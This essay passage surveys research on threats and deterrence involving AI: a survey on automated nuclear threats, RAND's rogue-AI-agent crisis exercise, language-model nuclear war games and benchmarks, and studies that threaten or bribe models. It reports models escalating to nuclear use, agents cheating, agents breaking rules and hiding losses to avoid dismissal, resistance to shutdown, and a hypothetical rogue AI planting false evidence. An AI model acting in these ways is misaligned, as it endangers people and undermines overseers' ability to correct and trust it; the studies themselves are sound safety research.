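*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) provides some evidence about threats that a machine would carry out. It reports a survey of more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that people controlled the launch, and others that a computer would launch automatically. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat and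 the politicians 9 points more likely to support backing down.

Oddly, the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, partly because people cannot bargain with a computer as they would with a person. That reason would not apply to an AI system that could negotiate, so such a system might get its way more easily by leaving the threat to a simpler machine that could not negotiate.

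## Staged crises with officials and with language models

The statistics on threats come from crises between states. No AI system has caused a comparable crisis, so researchers have had to stage them. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, Smith and colleagues asked officials and analysts to plan the American response to an attack by rogue AI agents. Other researchers have cast language models as national leaders or threatened the models themselves.

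### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with different participants each time. In each run, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond.

Participants first learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half of the exercise was set a week later. By then, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They had not communicated with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

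In all four runs, participants wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a way to shut down only the riskiest machines, and they wanted to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. Some would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

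Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Smith and colleagues also don't count how many people favoured each option. The exercise is therefore better evidence of which options well-informed people would think of than of what a government would do.

### Deterring an attacker nobody can identify

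What participants wanted to do in the first half depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Favoured response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

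The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help in locking down networks. A rogue AI would therefore have a reason to plant false evidence against China, which might lead two of its strongest opponents to fight each other. Participants in every run wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis, which might help the two governments recognise such a deception.

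Generous and colleagues point out that retaliation deters only attackers who expect people to identify them. Deterrence also depends on how often people would blame an AI system that had done nothing. Suppose the system would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation. If people would retaliate 60% of the time when it had attacked and never when it hadn't, an attack would bring an average loss of 30, so the system would hold back. But if people were so suspicious that they would retaliate 45% of the time even when it hadn't attacked, attacking would raise its risk of retaliation by only 15 percentage points. The added loss would average 7.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so the system would attack.

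Participants also wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. Threatening an AI system can't deter accidents, although threatening its owners might make them more careful.

Participants suggested some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyberdefences of vital infrastructure and the armed forces, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All of these work by denial, which is much more useful than punishment in the first days of a crisis because it doesn't require a known culprit.

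Uncertainty about further attacks made participants more willing to act aggressively. An AI system trying to avoid escalation would therefore need to convince people that it had stopped attacking, but the agents in the exercise never tried to do so. Participants said they would need to understand the agents' motives and psychology before they could communicate with them. Without communication, nobody could find out whether the agents would have yielded to a threat.

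### Language models in nuclear crises

Tests of language models can at least show how an AI system responds in a crisis, though the system usually plays a role in a conflict between other parties. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in a war game.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

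At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. The figures for each model cover the 14 times it played one of the two sides:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached threats against cities or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

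The first column somewhat overstates the use of nuclear weapons, because Payne ranks threats against cities above tactical strikes, so the column would include a model that threatened a city without firing anything.

The last column is misleading too, because GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Random accidents in the simulation replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and these turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser choices into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once. One critical post makes the same point in its title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

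No model ever made a concession, even when losing badly, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The models did sometimes reduce the violence. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which they did 45 times in about 650 choices.

Threats rarely worked in Payne's game, where opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. States complied fully with 41.4% of the threats in Sechser's dataset, even though full compliance is a stricter test than de-escalation. But the two rates are hard to compare, because many of the actions in Payne's game were attacks rather than threats. Some opponents would also have de-escalated anyway, so the 25% should be compared with the rate of de-escalation when there was no nuclear-level action.

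The rules made conceding a poor move. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. One side's gain was the other's loss, so few deals could leave both better off than fighting on, except to avoid mutual destruction. A side also had to stop its own military activities before it could propose a ceasefire. The briefings further discouraged restraint. According to one, allies would defect if the leader backed down, and according to another, failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

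The models weren't simply maximising territory. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often showed restraint while it was losing, accepting defeat but not offering concessions. It lost all four of these games against the other models.

In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight against the other models and escalated to at least tactical nuclear use every time, compared with one time in six without a deadline. Anyone who wants a machine to stop or disarm usually has to set a deadline, and this result suggests that doing so could provoke an attack. But the deadlines in the game came with different stories, some of which said that defeat meant destruction. An order to halt by noon, with a believable promise of safety afterwards, might have a very different effect.

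Payne also argues that believable threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they were making nuclear threats by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2 was equally credible when it played itself, but that game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. With one game for each pairing, the difference probably has more to do with the two models than with credibility.

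Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data on language models and not on how people fight wars. This is a serious objection to using the games to predict a crisis between governments, but it matters much less for predicting how an AI system would behave. They attribute the escalation to the published writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons and mostly keep their doubts private. If this explanation is right, developers might be able to make models more willing to yield by changing their training data.

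Models look more restrained in a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. When asked how far to escalate, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of these answers, depending on the model.

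GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain why the results differ. Payne's models faced an opponent turn after turn, and many were reacting to earlier nuclear moves. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, which makes it easier to be cautious but doesn't test how a model reacts when its first threat fails.

In a smaller follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options and propose something else. On arms control, models rejected the options in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperation with conditions. Models may therefore be more willing to make deals than most simulated crises let them show.

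### Chicken and the stag hunt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple games. One is chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. Another is the stag hunt, which Goldstein uses to model the choice between total and limited war. The scores are based on how often models chose the action that was best for the two sides together. In chicken this normally means that both sides yield, although in some scenarios it is just as good if only one does.

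| Model | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 85% |
| Average of all 15 models | 77% | 57% |

GPT-5.2 looks cooperative in chicken and uncooperative in the stag hunt, possibly because it is avoiding the worst outcome in both. Swerving in chicken avoids a crash, and refusing to cooperate in the stag hunt avoids cooperating alone. A system that always avoided the worst outcome would be fairly easy to threaten and hard to reassure. Qwen3 8B does the opposite in both games, so it might respond better to an offer of mutual restraint than to a threat.

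In Goldstein's example, people should hold back only if they think the AI is more than 50% likely to do the same. There is little reason to expect the stag hunt scores to carry over neatly to that choice, because each model was playing against itself in a story about somebody else's dilemma. If they did, people should hold back against Gemini 3 Flash but not against GPT-5.2, and the average score of 57% would be barely high enough to justify holding back.

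GPT-5.2's results also conflict with Payne's. The model usually yields in chicken, so one might expect it to make at least one concession in a long nuclear crisis, but it made none in Payne's game. This is probably because a concession there gave up territory without making the player safer, while yielding in chicken reliably prevents a crash. The difference supports the argument that assurance matters as much as force.

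Cobben and colleagues found that changing the game could increase socially beneficial choices by up to 31%, and that mediation helped most. A mediator whom both people and a rogue AI would trust may be harder to find.

### Threats and offers made to models

If deterrence works on AI agents as economists think it works on people, agents should obey a rule more often as the penalty for breaking it gets larger and more likely, however the rule is worded. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested this prediction on language models. Existing tests suggest that some models respond to deterrence, but not reliably.

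*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study based on criminology, gave AI agents an opportunity to cheat and tested whether a deterrent cue would stop them. The cue reduced cheating by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%. It had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen, even though these two models had cited deterrence most often when refusing to cheat in hypothetical questions. A model's answers to such questions are therefore a poor guide to whether a threat would stop it. The study compares these results with research showing that the certainty of being caught deters human offenders more than the announcement of a punishment. Operators may do better to build monitoring that a system can detect than to write warnings into its instructions.

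Threats can also make behaviour worse. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an AI agent that managed a company's financial records and faced dismissal if the company kept losing money. Models under this kind of pressure sometimes broke rules to protect themselves. The threat gave them a reason to make the company look profitable, whether or not it was. A port system told it would be deleted unless accidents stopped could likewise hide them.

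Unclear instructions may explain some of the resistance to shutdown that models have shown, including in Palisade Research's robot trial. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

A model that yields to a threat may not be weighing its losses. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, and the researchers had to tell them in the prompt not to. People could easily mistake this for successful deterrence. A model that gives in to any threat would also be dangerous to put in charge of a port, because anyone could coerce it.

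In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one model tried to coerce another into approving a request by threatening it. Some of the approval messages mentioned the threats or their consequences, but none gave them as a reason to approve. In one message, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved the request while writing that its review policy treated such pressure as irrelevant and that it was ignoring the pressure completely. The threat may have made no difference, or it may have influenced the model without appearing among its stated reasons, so a model's messages are weak evidence of whether a threat worked.

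Offering a reward is an alternative to making a threat. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that neither threats nor tips meaningfully improved models' overall scores on difficult academic tests. But a model that is already trying to answer a physics question can't do much better by trying harder, so this finding doesn't show whether a model would give up something it wants in exchange for payment.

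Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, came closer to that question by testing prompts that offered a model a deal or a way to object to its training. He hopes AI companies will work towards deals that models can believe. This is a small-scale version of the assurance problem, because a model usually can't tell whether an offer in a prompt is real. Researchers who make false offers to test models also give later models a reason to distrust true ones. Keeping even small promises could therefore be an easy way for people to build a record of honesty before they need it.

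### Wording, fictional stakes and new versions

Small changes in wording can affect these results more than the threat itself. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a scenario in which their side had nuclear weapons and the other side could not retaliate. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese ones. The language the model reasoned in seems to have mattered most. When its side was already winning and the prompt was in English, it launched 93% of the time if it had to reason in English and 37% if it had to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models launched nearly every time in every language.

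*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found that telling agents they were players in a simulation game could change their survival behaviour considerably. In another test, agents had to cross a lethal poison zone to fetch treasure, and the danger made some of them less likely to complete the task. This suggests that a threat of destruction can influence some models. But no real system was at risk, and an agent that recognised the simulation would have had no reason to avoid the poison.

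The same problem affects every test described here, because none of them had real stakes. Losing one of Payne's simulated wars has no effect on the model, and the officials in RAND's exercise knew that nobody in Los Angeles had died. Cobben and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it, and found them in only 0.34% of cases. However, a model could notice that a scenario was artificial without saying so.

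Language models can make different decisions when given the same prompt. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A threat that usually works could therefore still leave some copies of an AI system fighting. If each copy yields to a threat 80% of the time and five copies decide independently, all five will yield only about 33% of the time.

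The models also change faster than researchers can study them. When Cobben and colleagues repeated part of their test, they couldn't include Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Pro because their developers had already withdrawn them. Newer versions have replaced all three models in Payne's games. An army that had learned to deter one version of a port's software would have to test the next version before relying on the same threat, and an update during a crisis could leave no time for testing.
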